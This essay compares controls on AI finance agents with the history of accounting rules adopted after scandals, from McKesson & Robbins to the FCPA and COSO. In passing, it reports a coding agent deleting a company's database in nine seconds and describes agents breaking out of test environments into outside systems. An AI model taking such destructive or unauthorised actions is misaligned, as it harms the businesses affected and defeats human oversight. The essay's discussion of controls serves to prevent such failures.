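# Will controls on AI agents arrive only after a defining scandal?

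## Internal controls, AI agents and the question

An internal control is a procedure inside an organisation that prevents or detects errors, theft and unauthorised acts. Examples include requiring two people to sign a large cheque and comparing a company's books with its bank statement each month. Lawmakers and professional bodies have often made such procedures compulsory only after an accounting scandal. Companies now hand some of the same work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as running code, moving money or changing records, with limited human direction. Agent controls are the limits and checks on what an agent may do: permissions, approval of risky actions, logs, monitoring, a way to stop it, and outside audit. Will these controls also arrive only after a scandal?

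A widely used description of internal control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) defines it as a process that people from the board of directors down carry out to give "reasonable assurance" that the organisation runs well, reports reliably and obeys the law. Because that assurance is not absolute, a control makes a bad payment less likely but can't rule it out. Some controls are preventive and stop the act, while others are detective and find it afterwards.

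### Paying an invoice

Suppose a factory needs forty pumps. An engineer requests them, and a manager who may spend up to $20,000 approves the request. The purchasing office sends a supplier an order for forty pumps at $450 each, $18,000 in all. The warehouse counts the delivery and records thirty-eight. The supplier then invoices for all forty. A clerk compares the order, the warehouse receipt and the invoice (accountants call this a three-way match), notices that two pumps are missing and prepares a payment of $17,100 for the thirty-eight that arrived. A second person releases the money. The system logs who did what, and when. At the end of the month, somebody who handles neither orders nor payments reconciles the account, which means checking the company's own record against the bank's.

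The steps are ordinary, and Siddique's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Procure-to-Pay (P2P)* lists much the same sequence: request, choice of supplier, order, invoice check, payment. The spending limit is just as ordinary. Under the *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office writes for federal agencies, only people acting within their authority may approve a transaction, and there can be several layers of approval where the risk is higher.

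Separating the clerk from the person who releases the money matters most for preventing theft. This is an example of segregation of duties, which means that no single person or system can both carry out and approve a transaction. A clerk who invents a supplier and bills the company for imaginary pumps still needs somebody else to send the money.

Once a year, an outside auditor picks a sample of payments and traces each one back to the original request. Some companies must also publish a management report on internal control, in which they state whether their internal controls work. Some also need an auditor attestation, in which the outside auditor gives an opinion on that statement or on the controls themselves.

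### The same invoice with an AI agent

*The Integrator Advantage*, a 2026 paper on agents in smaller companies, has a blueprint for an agent that does almost exactly the clerk's job. The agent reads the invoice, checks the supplier's details, does the three-way match, writes a note on any mismatch and proposes a payment. It cannot edit supplier records, so it cannot swap in a new bank account, and it cannot release money above a threshold on its own. Finance staff stay accountable for the result.

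Most of the old system survives the change. The engineer, the manager and the warehouse do what they did before. The spending limit arguably works better, since software refuses a payment that a busy manager might approve without checking. Reconciliation works as before, because the bank statement is the same whoever made the payment. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) includes a case in which a model recorded expected expenses from past invoices and missed a supplier's switch from monthly to quarterly billing. The accounting team caught the error in its normal month-end review.

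The agent's own settings are one new thing that needs protection. In another of COSO's examples, an agent may record a match by itself only when its confidence passes a tested threshold and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, and several people must approve any change to the threshold. The old manuals didn't need such a rule because nobody can make a human clerk accept weaker matches by editing a configuration file.

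Three of the familiar controls do badly.

**Shared credentials.** Programs often run under a service account, a login that belongs to no particular person. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that the audit trail weakens when agents share one. The log for the pumps might correctly show that "payments-service" released $17,100 at 14:02, but if five agents and two engineers use that login, it wouldn't show which of them did it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single agent has access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments, and decades of financial controls collapse into one identity.

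Separate identities are the obvious fix. The accounting system in *AccountAgent* (2026) logs every action with its actor and time, and its access rules stop any one role from both recording and approving a transaction. A good log also has to cover more than the payment, because a company that keeps only the receipt cannot prove that anybody authorised it. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) divides the evidence into what came before the action (who gave the authority, on what data, under which limits and approvals) and what came after it (what the bank did, whether the service arrived, how the books recorded it). PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* describes a practical exercise in which an auditor picks one agent transaction at random and the company tries to rebuild the whole chain of evidence across all its systems.

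**Speed.** Suppose a company requires no second approval for payments under $5,000 and reconciles the account every evening. A clerk who pays sixty invoices a day can send out at most $300,000 before the check. An agent that pays one every ten seconds for eight hours makes 2,880 payments, which raises the ceiling to $14.4 million. The company lacks a limit on the running total and an automatic stop, which KPMG calls a circuit-breaker. Watching the agent is a poor substitute. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) recounts how a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, in nine seconds while the founder was monitoring the agent.

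When one AI agent prepares payments and another approves them, each with its own login, the organisation chart looks right, so it is easy to miss that both may run on the same model. KPMG points out that a single flaw would then affect both. As an illustration, if each checker misses one forged invoice in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). But if two copies of one model read the same document, the second could be almost certain to miss any forgery the first missed, and both would then miss close to one in ten. A forger who finds wording that fools the model would get past both agents.

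In *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls*, Ben Palacio, an IT analyst for a Californian county, would bar any AI system from approving its own actions or validating its own outputs, a rule borrowed from financial software. Using two different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, and a human approver helps to the extent that the person examines the work. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, a guide by the consultancy Uniqus, argues that the agent has in effect made the judgment if the approval is only a quick check.

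Outside auditors have faced automation before. When companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer" (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*). In July 2026, KPMG (2026) reported that most finance leaders thought AI that supports a human decision was manageable, but saw AI that carries out controls by itself as a challenge for today's audit frameworks.

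### Three ways a control can arrive

Voluntary adoption means that firms adopt a control that the law does not require. A professional standard is a rule that a profession or standards body sets, and it binds through membership, contract or audit practice. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and the state enforces it.

The same control can be mandatory for one organisation and optional for another. Federal agencies in the United States must follow the standards in GAO's *The Green Book*, while private companies may treat them as advice. COSO published guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance does not by itself bind anyone, but companies already assess their controls against COSO's general framework, so auditors could come to expect companies to follow the guidance too.

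This is why "before or after the scandal?" can have several right answers for one control, such as the independent audit. *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, a speech from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, approvingly quotes Charles Haskins, an early leader of American accounting who died in 1903, as saying that no business could run economically without regular examination by an independent auditor. Audits were an established practice well before the crash of 1929, but the legal duty came afterward, with the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934. Accounting Today's *Building the architecture before the crash* acknowledges that these acts mandated independent verification but did not create it. Agent controls need the same sorting, because whether an event like the White House accord of September 2026 came early or late depends on which kind of control it is.

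### What makes a scandal a defining one

A defining scandal is a publicly known failure that people blame on missing controls and that somebody names as the reason for a later rule. A fraud that a company settles quietly does not count, because the public never learns of it. Neither does a huge loss that everyone puts down to bad luck or a falling market. The last condition is the strictest, because it requires a text, such as the rule itself, a committee report or a statement by the people who proposed the rule, that cites the failure as a reason for acting.

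The same test for a defining scandal applies to an accounting fraud of 1938 and an AI incident of 2026, but only the fraud can have had time to pass it fully. When an AI agent leaves its test environment and reaches outside systems without authorisation (a breakout), the public learns of it once the company discloses it, and critics may blame missing controls within the hour. Whether the breakout was a defining scandal depends on what rule-makers write afterwards, perhaps years later.

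Passing the test does not prove that the scandal caused the rule. Politicians like to cite a recent disaster to support a bill they already wanted. Some reforms are drafted before the scandal that gets them adopted, and in those cases the scandal may explain when the rule was adopted but very little of its content.

### Rules after failure, or before it?

A 2026 series of essays in the trade publication Accounting Today argues that rules come only after failure. The opening essay, *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, says that accountants built every instrument of independent audit "after a failure that made its necessity undeniable". The last essay summarizes the pattern as "failure, mandate, architecture". *The AI Pecora Moment*, also in Accounting Today, describes the historical model.

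Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, became chief counsel of a stalled Senate inquiry into Wall Street in January 1933. He used subpoenaed records to question leading bankers, and the hearings made the front pages daily. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*, Congress relied heavily on that testimony when it passed the Banking Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

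The essays find no equivalent for AI, because no failure has yet been serious enough to make lawmakers' inaction indefensible. The trigger need not be spectacular. Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* imagines a public record showing that AI companies could foresee that professionals would rely on their systems, knew the systems' limits, and did not disclose enough. The essayist wants accountants to start examining AI systems now, and expects the usual sequence of failure followed by regulation if they don't.

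The Pecora comparison fits the prediction better than the advice. Pecora started before the new laws existed, but more than three years after the crash, and the crash alone had not settled who was to blame. Before he arrived, Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange, could still tell the senators that "The Exchange is a perfect institution" (quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*). Turning the disaster into a case against particular practices required an examiner with the power to demand documents. If the same holds for AI, a bad incident may change little until someone with subpoena power obtains the logs.

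The opposing view is that firms, insurers and professions often act first, out of self-interest. A company that pays a forged invoice loses its own money. An insurer that covers the loss can make controls a condition of the policy, and an accountant who signs off on bad figures may face a lawsuit. There is decent evidence for this view from 2026. COSO published its guidance without being required to by statute. KPMG found that finance departments were mostly keeping AI out of journal entries and the core financial statements because of worries about governance and audit. CPA Practice Advisor's *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* gives accountants five controls to put in writing before an agent works on a client's month-end accounts, starting with a list of every agent and the one named person responsible for its output.

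Surveys suggest that early action is not widespread, though. The same article cites a KPMG survey in which only 42 percent of leaders called their organisations fully ready for outside assurance. ICAEW reports a Deloitte finding that 85 percent of corporations intend to deploy agents but 21 percent have mature policies for governing them. In another survey ICAEW cites, 64 percent of enterprise leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared.

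Examples alone won't settle the dispute, because anyone who starts from famous laws and looks backwards will find famous scandals and miss both the scandals that led to no new rules and the controls that spread without a scandal. That is why the statistical evidence on scandals and regulation matters. It is more useful to ask who bore the loss in each case. A company has good reason to stop its own agent from paying for pumps that don't exist, whether or not the law requires it. In a breakout, the damage may fall on a stranger whose systems the agent has entered, so the company has a weaker interest in good controls.

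## McKesson and Robbins, 1938: auditing rules changed within a year

Most public companies were already audited before Congress made audits compulsory. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, searched the annual reports of 1,528 public companies for an auditor's statement. Fewer than 30 percent had an auditor in 1900, and about 80 percent did in 1933. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the new federal stock market regulator, to require audited annual reports from listed companies. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that this raised the audit rate by at most eight percentage points, and by only four to six after allowing for the upward trend.

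Companies on the New York Stock Exchange made up 56 percent of the sample, and the share of them that were audited was probably higher than 80 percent. According to Fritz, a curator for the SEC Historical Society, accountants told a Senate committee in 1933 that almost all companies listed there already had independent auditors. The accountants were lobbying for the work at the time, so they may have exaggerated. But the exchange had been asking listing companies to commit to annual audits since April 1932.

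The exchange's request was a private step between voluntary adoption and the legal duty. Scandal played some part even before the law required audits. Bourveau and colleagues find that audit rates tended to rise after corporate scandals, and that unaudited companies began adopting audits faster in 1929. A company may volunteer for a control because another company's failure has frightened its investors.

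The new laws did not specify what an auditor had to do. In 1939 Time magazine still described the functions of the country's 17,000 or so certified public accountants as "virtually unregulated by law". Auditors followed custom in choosing which checks to make, and McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had spent years exploiting the gaps.

### The invented drug trade

F. Donald Coster, the president of McKesson & Robbins, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for fraud. Foster and Strauch (2009), in *Auditing Cases That Made A Difference*, recount that he once bribed customs officials to understate the weight of imported cheese, and later borrowed from banks against crates that supposedly held valuable human hair but actually held barbershop sweepings. As Coster, he started a company in 1923 that sold hair tonic and other products containing enough alcohol to interest bootleggers. He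 hired Price Waterhouse to audit it in 1925 and bought McKesson & Robbins, a respected old firm, the next year.

Three of his brothers helped him, also under false names. One became assistant treasurer and another ran shipping, receiving and warehousing at the company's offices in Bridgeport, Connecticut. The third managed a set of dummy firms from outside the company.

The SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) summarize its investigation of the scheme as it worked from the middle of 1935. McKesson pretended to buy crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who supposedly kept the goods in their own warehouses. An agent called W. W. Smith & Company pretended to sell the drugs to foreign customers and ship them straight from Canada. A Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, supposedly paid the suppliers and collected from the customers. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were either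 fictitious or fronts, and the drugs did not exist. According to Foster and Strauch, the outside brother typed the paperwork in Brooklyn, using a different typewriter for each firm. Most of it went to an office in Montreal, where a typist put it in fresh envelopes and posted it back.

Each imaginary round of buying and selling put a profit on the books. Since no real money came in, the company had to record the profit as more drugs in Canada or more money owed by customers. In 1937 it recorded $18.2 million of invented sales and a gross profit of $1.8 million on them. At the end of that year it reported more than $87 million of assets. About $19 million of this did not exist: $10 million of inventories (goods in stock), $9 million of receivables (money that customers owe) and $75,000 in the bank. The invented assets had grown to about $21 million by the time the fraud came to light on or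 about 5 December 1938.

McKesson also lost real money, about $2.9 million of the roughly $24.8 million it paid out in connection with the scheme. Before 1931 it paid cash for the fictitious purchases and got most of the money back disguised as payments from customers.

### Why the audit missed it

Price Waterhouse spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, according to a confidential letter to members from the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body. Its staff checked customers' balances against the ledgers and a sample of charges against invoices and shipping notices, and compared drug prices with the trade journals. They received letters from the five suppliers confirming the stock, and they saw from Manning's statements that customers were paying after the year end. It all matched because the same family was behind all of it. Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*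 quotes a Price Waterhouse man's reaction to the news: "Why, that's the best-run department in the business."

The auditors did not write to the customers. They raised the idea with Coster, who asked them not to, and they decided it was unnecessary because the accounts looked excellent and W. W. Smith had guaranteed them against losses of up to $900,000. They also did not look at the drugs. Even when the company claimed to keep the imaginary stock at its Bridgeport plant, before it claimed the stock was in Canada, the auditors relied on inventory sheets signed by employees.

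According to the SEC's figures, the auditors spent only about 3 percent of their time, or roughly 630 of the 21,000 hours, on the two units that contained the fraud, even though those units held about 30 percent of the reported assets.

Price Waterhouse argued that no practical system of internal checks can withstand a conspiracy led by the company's own president, and that such conspiracies are too rare to justify the cost of looking for them. The first claim is hard to dispute. McKesson separated some duties on paper, with one man handling the drug purchases and another the stock. But the two were brothers working for a third brother, which defeated the control in much the same way that a shared flaw defeats two AI agents checking each other.

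The auditors needed evidence from outside the company's own papers. The SEC pointed out that if the same staff had examined every transaction, they would only have read more forgeries. It also thought that alert auditors should have noticed the fraud during fourteen years of odd circumstances, although it accepted that the procedures used, in form and scope, "substantially conformed" to what accountants then considered mandatory.

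### Two remedies that already existed

To confirm receivables, an auditor writes directly to a client's customers and asks whether they owe the amounts in the client's books. In a weaker version, the auditor asks for a reply only if the figure is wrong. The letters would probably have ended the fraud at McKesson, because the foreign customers were real firms that had not done the recorded business with the company. To observe a stock count, the auditor goes to the warehouse, watches the client's staff count the goods and may have them recount some items. This lets the auditor check that the goods exist, but the auditor does not value them or take over the count.

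Neither idea was new. The SEC described both as better practice that many accountants already used, and Price Waterhouse had made limited inspections of stock at McKesson's wholesale houses, the genuine part of the business. According to the first of the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), some auditors had attended stock counts and written to customers, usually by arrangement with the client or where a particular case seemed to need it. Relying on the client's agreement was a serious weakness, because a dishonest president could refuse.

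The scandal therefore contributed very little to the content of the reform. What it did was turn two optional checks into normal ones.

### From exposure to rule in five months

The SEC ordered hearings on 29 December 1938. They ran from 5 January to 25 April 1939, with 46 witnesses. Two weeks later, on 9 May, the institute's council adopted a report called "Extensions of Auditing Procedure". The report made both checks generally accepted practice for audits in which stock or receivables were significant.

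The institute revised the text in September, after four months of argument. Some accountants worried that "physical tests" of stock would make them responsible for the count, so the institute clarified that the auditor's job was to observe. It also relaxed the May version's rule that auditors had to disclose skipping either check, letting them stay silent if the check was not "practicable and reasonable" and other methods had given enough assurance. An auditor who skipped a practicable check still had to state a clear exception. The institute sent the combined document to members on 18 October.

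The SEC published its conclusions more than a year later, in December 1940. It endorsed the two checks and declined to write detailed audit rules. In February 1941, however, it amended its requirements for auditors' certificates. Auditors of companies that filed with the SEC now had to state whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards. They also had to name any normal procedure they had omitted on a significant item and explain why. This restored much of the disclosure that the institute had dropped in September. It also gave the profession's standards some legal force, because an auditor who ignored them would have to admit it or make a false statement in a federal filing.

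McKesson passes the test for a defining scandal, though the government's documents show this more clearly than the accountants' do. In its 1941 release, the SEC cited the McKesson report by name as a basis for the new certificate. The institute referred only to "the late disclosure of conditions existing in exceptional cases". It said it was responding to "widespread demand" and maintained that the old methods had nearly always been good enough.

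The new standard would not have stopped every version of the fraud. It accepted written confirmation from outside warehouses for the goods they held, and Coster's brother had forged documents of that kind. If the amounts were large, the auditor had to inquire further, but the standard did not specify which inquiries to make.

### Why the accountants moved before the government

Private auditors had nearly lost this work in 1933, when Congress considered having government employees audit companies. Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, credits Colonel Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, with influencing Congress to choose private auditors instead. McKesson gave supporters of government audits a strong argument.

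Some accountants quickly saw the danger to their profession. *Members' Comments on the McKesson & Robbins Case* (Carey, 1939) contains extracts from members' letters, which the institute's secretary sent to the executive committee on 19 January. A member in Ohio warned that SEC examination of listed companies "would sound the death knell to auditing by independent public accountants". A New York member had found the idea of SEC regulation abhorrent but, angry at the institute's first public statement, was now inclined to favour it. A member in Georgia asked why auditors spent so much time verifying perhaps $3 million of cash and, in some cases, practically none on perhaps $40 million of inventories. The secretary selected these few extracts, so they show what the leadership was reading that month but can't establish what most accountants thought.

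The institute's leaders also knew what the SEC wanted. Its representatives met the SEC's chairman on 4 January, the day before the hearings opened, and promised cooperation. In March, the institute sent members a letter listing the broad questions that SEC lawyers kept raising. The first was whether auditors should have a duty to spot-check inventory and confirm some receivables directly. Nine weeks later, the institute agreed that they should.

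The two extra checks were fairly cheap, which helped the council act quickly. The institute warned that examining every transaction would impose a "prohibitive cost" on most businesses, while the two checks would add some expense and could rely on samples. Some auditors already knew how to do them. If the obvious remedy had been a new and expensive technique, the council might well have taken longer than five months.

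In its 1940 report the SEC gave the profession's early action as a reason for not prescribing audit steps itself, and said it preferred this arrangement "until experience should prove the contrary". The 1939 standard was not purely self-regulation. No statute required it, but the institute acted during and just after a federal investigation, knowing that the SEC could set its own rules. The case supports a narrower claim, that a profession can move very fast when a regulator is about to act and a tested remedy is available.

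### The fraud that changed less

Ten months before McKesson collapsed, another listed company, Interstate Hosiery Mills, found that its accounts were fabricated. It made silk stockings and traded on the New York Curb Exchange, the forerunner of the American Stock Exchange. *Development of modern auditing standards* (Heier and Leach-López, 2010) describes how the company let Raymond Marien, who worked for its outside auditors, Homes & Davis, also supervise the bookkeepers at its mill in Lansdale, Pennsylvania. He was in effect auditing his own work.

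From 1934 to 1937 Marien kept accurate books at the mill and sent invented figures to head office. By the end he had inflated the company's assets by about $1.9 million, close to 40 percent of the total, and turned a 1937 loss of about $57,000 into a large profit. Nobody at head office compared the two sets of figures. The company found out in February 1938 only because its bank replied to a request for cancelled cheques, and the company's secretary had never made that request. Marien had forged two of the cheques. The company asked him to stay on and finish the annual report, and he forged four more. The six forged cheques came to about $2,000. His reason for inflating the accounts is still unknown.

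Homes & Davis did confirm receivables, but this did not expose the fraud. The partner in charge thumbed through the replies, and expert witnesses told the SEC that a reviewer did not need to match the confirmed amounts to the report. In March 1939 the SEC concluded that if this was the usual way of reviewing an assistant's work, the practice needed thorough revision. The profession adopted a formal standard on supervising assistants in 1948, ten years after the fraud was exposed.

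Several differences may explain why the response to Interstate was so much slower. Heier and Leach-López note that McKesson pushed Interstate off the front pages, and McKesson involved about ten times as much in invented assets. Interstate's auditor, Homes & Davis, had about 90 employees, and people could dismiss its failure as one firm's sloppiness. McKesson's auditor, Price Waterhouse, was the largest auditor of public companies in the sample that Bourveau and colleagues studied, which made it much harder to argue that the profession's customs were sound. The remedy for Interstate was also vaguer, because "proper" supervision is a matter of degree, while it is easy to tell whether an auditor attended the stock count. All of these differences would favor a slower response to Interstate, so comparing the two cases cannot show how much each one mattered.

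Heier and Leach-López give Interstate more credit than this, tracing modern principles of auditor independence, supervision and management responsibility back to it. They may be right about the ideas, but Interstate was a weak trigger for binding rules. Congress did not ban auditors from keeping the books they audit until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after much larger frauds.

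## Foreign bribery and the slow spread of internal control rules, 1973 to 1992

The auditing reforms of 1939 changed what outside auditors did, but listed companies could still have poor internal controls or almost none. Federal law first required them to have adequate controls in 1977, in response to a bribery scandal that grew out of the Watergate investigation.

In 1973 the Watergate Special Prosecutor charged several companies and executives with using corporate money for illegal contributions to American political campaigns. The SEC took an interest because shareholders might have had a right to know about the payments. According to the SEC's *Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976), a report to the Senate banking committee, its staff found that companies had falsified their records to hide the payments. Some also kept secret slush funds, which a few executives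 could spend without accounting for the money, and part of that money had gone to foreign officials.

In its complaint against General Tire and Rubber, for example, the SEC alleged that the company had disguised political money as bonuses and pay rises. It also alleged that senior managers of the international division had approved a slush fund of up to $3.9 million, which paid foreign officials among others, and that the company had spent another $150,000 on getting off the Arab League's boycott list. General Tire settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

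By May 1976 the SEC had brought fourteen such cases and suspected there were far more, so it invited companies to come forward through a voluntary disclosure programme. A company that joined had to investigate the previous five years, using people who had no part in the payments, and then publish the main facts. The SEC did not promise immunity, but taking part made enforcement less likely, and a company usually did not have to name the people it had paid.

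Ninety-five companies had made disclosures by the spring of 1976, about half of them reporting payments to foreign officials. GAO's *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981) puts the final total at more than 450 companies and more than $300 million in payments.

In a July 1975 survey, nearly half of American executives saw nothing wrong with paying foreign officials to win or keep contracts. Four companies told the SEC they planned to continue certain payments. Senate hearings had meanwhile exposed payments by the aircraft maker Lockheed in Japan and Europe, which caused political trouble in several allied countries. President Ford set up a task force on the subject in April 1976, and a law journal article, *Improper Corporate Payments*, called the affair the second half of Watergate.

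### A bribery scandal and an accounting rule

Congress was already considering a bill that would ban certain foreign payments. The SEC would not endorse the ban, which it thought raised questions of trade and foreign policy outside its field. It asked instead for a ban on falsifying company records, a ban on lying to auditors, and a requirement that companies maintain internal accounting controls. It reasoned that executives seldom pay a bribe and also record it accurately, so bribery would be much harder to hide if companies had to keep honest books.

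In December 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which banned bribing foreign officials and required companies to keep accurate records and adequate controls. The accounting requirements apply to companies that file with the SEC even if they do no business abroad.

The Act requires controls that give "reasonable assurances" on four points:

- Transactions happen only with "management's general or specific authorization". A general authorisation is a standing rule, such as a spending limit, and a specific one covers a single deal.
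- Staff record transactions well enough to prepare proper financial statements and keep track of assets.
- People can get at the assets only as management allows.
- At reasonable intervals, someone compares the recorded assets with the existing ones and acts on any differences.

At the factory that ordered forty pumps, these are roughly the manager's approval, the log, the limits on who can release money, and the monthly reconciliation.

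The SEC explained in its 1976 report that it had taken the four objectives from section 320.28 of Statement on Auditing Standards No. 1, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) published in 1973. The SEC's *Report to Congress on the Accounting Profession and the Commission's Oversight Role* (1980) describes the Act's wording as "almost verbatim" the same. The control provision was therefore a ready-made proposal, taken from a professional standard that helped auditors decide how far they could rely on a client's controls and had nothing in particular to do with bribery.

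The affair easily passes the test for a defining scandal, because the SEC cited the secret payments and false records in its report as the reason for the control rule. But the scandal explains when the rule came much better than what it required, as was also true of the two audit checks adopted after McKesson.

Internal controls were also an imperfect remedy for the bribery that had prompted them. Of the 89 companies that had disclosed payments outside the enforcement cases, 40 reported that at least one member of management had known of the conduct, approved it or taken part, as did all six companies that had filed special reports after enforcement cases. A control that checks for management's authorisation does little to stop a bribe that management has authorised. The duty to keep accurate records was more likely to expose such a bribe, provided that someone who was not involved checked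 the records. The SEC therefore asked the New York Stock Exchange to consider requiring audit committees of independent directors, and the exchange required them from 1978.

### What companies did about the law

GAO sent questionnaires to 250 companies picked at random from Fortune's list of the 1,000 largest industrial firms. Almost all that replied had reviewed their controls because of the Act, and more than three quarters of those that did a review had made changes. They documented their controls, tested them more, and strengthened internal audit, the company's own staff who check its controls. The Wall Street Journal nicknamed the law the "Internal Auditor Full Employment Act of 1977".

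More than half of the respondents had rewritten their codes of conduct in the four years before the Act passed, while the disclosures were coming out, and a quarter saw no need for further changes afterwards. Many companies therefore acted voluntarily, though often in response to the scandal.

About 55 percent of respondents thought that complying with the accounting provisions had cost more than it was worth. Of these, half said their accounting and auditing costs had risen by 11 to 35 percent, and another 22 percent said they had risen by more. The companies made these estimates themselves, and many of them disliked the law. GAO had no independent measure of the benefits. Researchers for the Financial Executives Research Foundation found that it was rarely feasible to measure either costs or benefits objectively.

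Much of the anger was about the absence of the word "material" from the Act. An error in a company's accounts is material if it is large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. A committee of the American Bar Association read the Act as covering only material failures. The SEC disagreed, pointing out that the Act requires records "in reasonable detail", a phrase that was not in the SEC's own draft. It also argued that a materiality test would make the provision too narrow.

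The figures support the SEC's position. The admitted payments averaged roughly $670,000 per company, spread over several years. The smallest company in Fortune's top 500 had sales of $379 million in 1978, so even if paid in a single year, that amount would have been less than 0.2 percent of its sales. Under an ordinary materiality test, most large companies could have kept a slush fund without breaking the accounting rules.

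Companies still had a real grievance. Wilful violations carried up to five years in prison, and nobody could tell them in advance how good a control system had to be. The law had turned a list that accountants wrote to guide their own judgment into a criminal statute. In January 1981 the SEC's chairman promised that innocent bookkeeping mistakes would not lead to enforcement. GAO wanted Congress to repeal the criminal penalties for violating the accounting provisions and to consider a separate penalty for people who knowingly falsified records. By June 1981 there were also proposals to narrow the provisions, including one listed by Shad (1981) that would have defined "reasonable assurances" as a weighing of costs against benefits.

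### The control report that the SEC proposed and withdrew

The 1977 Act required companies to have internal controls but not to disclose whether they worked. The idea of a management report that would do this was also already in circulation. The Cohen Commission, which the AICPA had set up in 1974, the year after the Equity Funding insurance fraud came to light, had recommended that companies publish a report on management's responsibilities, including an assessment of their control systems. The Financial Executives Institute endorsed such reports in 1978 and issued guidelines for writing them.

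On 30 April 1979 the SEC proposed to make reporting on internal controls compulsory in two stages. In the first year, management would give its opinion on whether the company's controls met the Act's objectives on the date of the balance sheet. Management would also describe any material weakness that the auditors had pointed out and the company had not corrected, and explain why. From the second year, management's opinion would cover the whole period, and the company would also need an auditor's attestation.

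The proposal met strong opposition. Many commenters saw it as a demand that companies report on their own compliance with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The proposal was meant to encourage candour, but the SEC had used the Act's four objectives as the standard, so a company that disclosed a weakness might be giving the agency evidence that it had broken the law.

The other main complaint was the cost of the auditors' work. Accounting firms told the SEC that without a materiality threshold the expense could be limitless, and that auditors would have to invent limits the SEC had declined to set. Their objection is a little more persuasive because they stood to earn fees from the examinations, although they also risked being sued.

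Finally, companies argued that they were already doing this voluntarily and asked the SEC not to pre-empt them. More and more annual reports contained some kind of management report, and the AICPA was writing a standard for auditors' opinions on control systems.

The last argument gave the SEC a reason to withdraw its proposal for compulsory reports on controls. *Opening Statement of the Honorable Harold M. Williams* (Williams, 1980), the chairman's remarks at the meeting of 28 May, supported withdrawal. Williams called the Act's control requirement a "business truism", since no enterprise of any size could operate without reasonable records and safeguards. He said the aim was to make management take responsibility for controls, and if companies did that without a compulsory report, "so much the better". In its notice of withdrawal in the *News Digest* (1980), the SEC promised to monitor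 voluntary reporting until the spring of 1982 and then reconsider.

The SEC told Congress that it still thought a report on controls would be useful to investors, and that it did not accept all the objections. But it had much less leverage than it had held over the accountants in 1939. The review it was offering companies was two years off, Congress had already legislated in response to the bribery scandal, and nobody had yet pointed to a new disaster that a control report would have prevented. The SEC did not propose such a rule again until 1988.

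### The Treadway Commission and the missing yardstick

Several spectacular financial failures in the early and middle 1980s revived the subject. *The Treadway Commission Report*, a 1989 speech, lists several, including Drysdale Government Securities, E.S.M. Government Securities and the Baldwin-United Corporation, and mentions congressional hearings. In June 1985, five private accounting organisations responded by setting up the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting, usually called the Treadway Commission after its chairman, James Treadway, a former SEC commissioner. These five are the "sponsoring organizations" in COSO's name.

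In October 1987 the Treadway Commission (1987) recommended that every public company include a management report in its annual report, and appended guidelines for writing one. The SEC accepted the idea and proposed a rule in July 1988.

This rule was gentler than the 1979 one. Management would still have to assess whether its controls over financial reporting were effective at year-end, but only for material matters, which addressed one of the old complaints. The outside auditor would only read the report and note any material inconsistency with the financial statements. Instead of disclosing uncorrected weaknesses, as under the 1979 rule, the company would say how it had responded to significant recommendations from its auditors.

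Akers (1991), in *SEC Proposed Rules on Report of Management Responsibilities*, analysed the 115 comment letters. The writers generally supported a management report but disliked the SEC's proposed contents. Of those who discussed the assessment of effectiveness, about 80 percent opposed it. Of those who discussed the auditors' recommendations, about 90 percent did not want to publish their responses to them, partly because "significant" had no clear definition and partly because they feared auditors and managers would talk less frankly.

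Respondents objected to the assessment with good reason, because the SEC had not said what an effective control system was. The four objectives in the 1977 Act state what controls should achieve, but they offer little help in judging whether a particular system is good enough. One company might judge itself against a strict standard and another against a lax one, and both could call their controls effective. Respondents expected the reports to be either boilerplate or misleading to readers who did not know which standard the company had used. Most also thought that auditors would have to do extra work to protect themselves from lawsuits, whatever the proposal assumed.

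The SEC never adopted the 1988 rule, so the failures of the 1980s led to hearings, a commission and a recommendation, but no general duty to report on controls.

### The COSO framework of 1992

The Treadway Commission's sponsors also commissioned the missing yardstick. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand did the research, and COSO published the result in 1992 as *Internal Control — Integrated Framework*, the first edition of the 2013 document. It divides internal control into five components:

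- **Control environment:** the attitude to controls that the directors and senior managers set, including their integrity and the way they assign authority.
- **Risk assessment:** working out what could go wrong, such as a supplier who sends forged invoices.
- **Control activities:** the approvals, reconciliations and segregation of duties that most people think of as "controls".
- **Information and communication:** getting the right facts to the people who need them, including a route for bad news to travel upwards.
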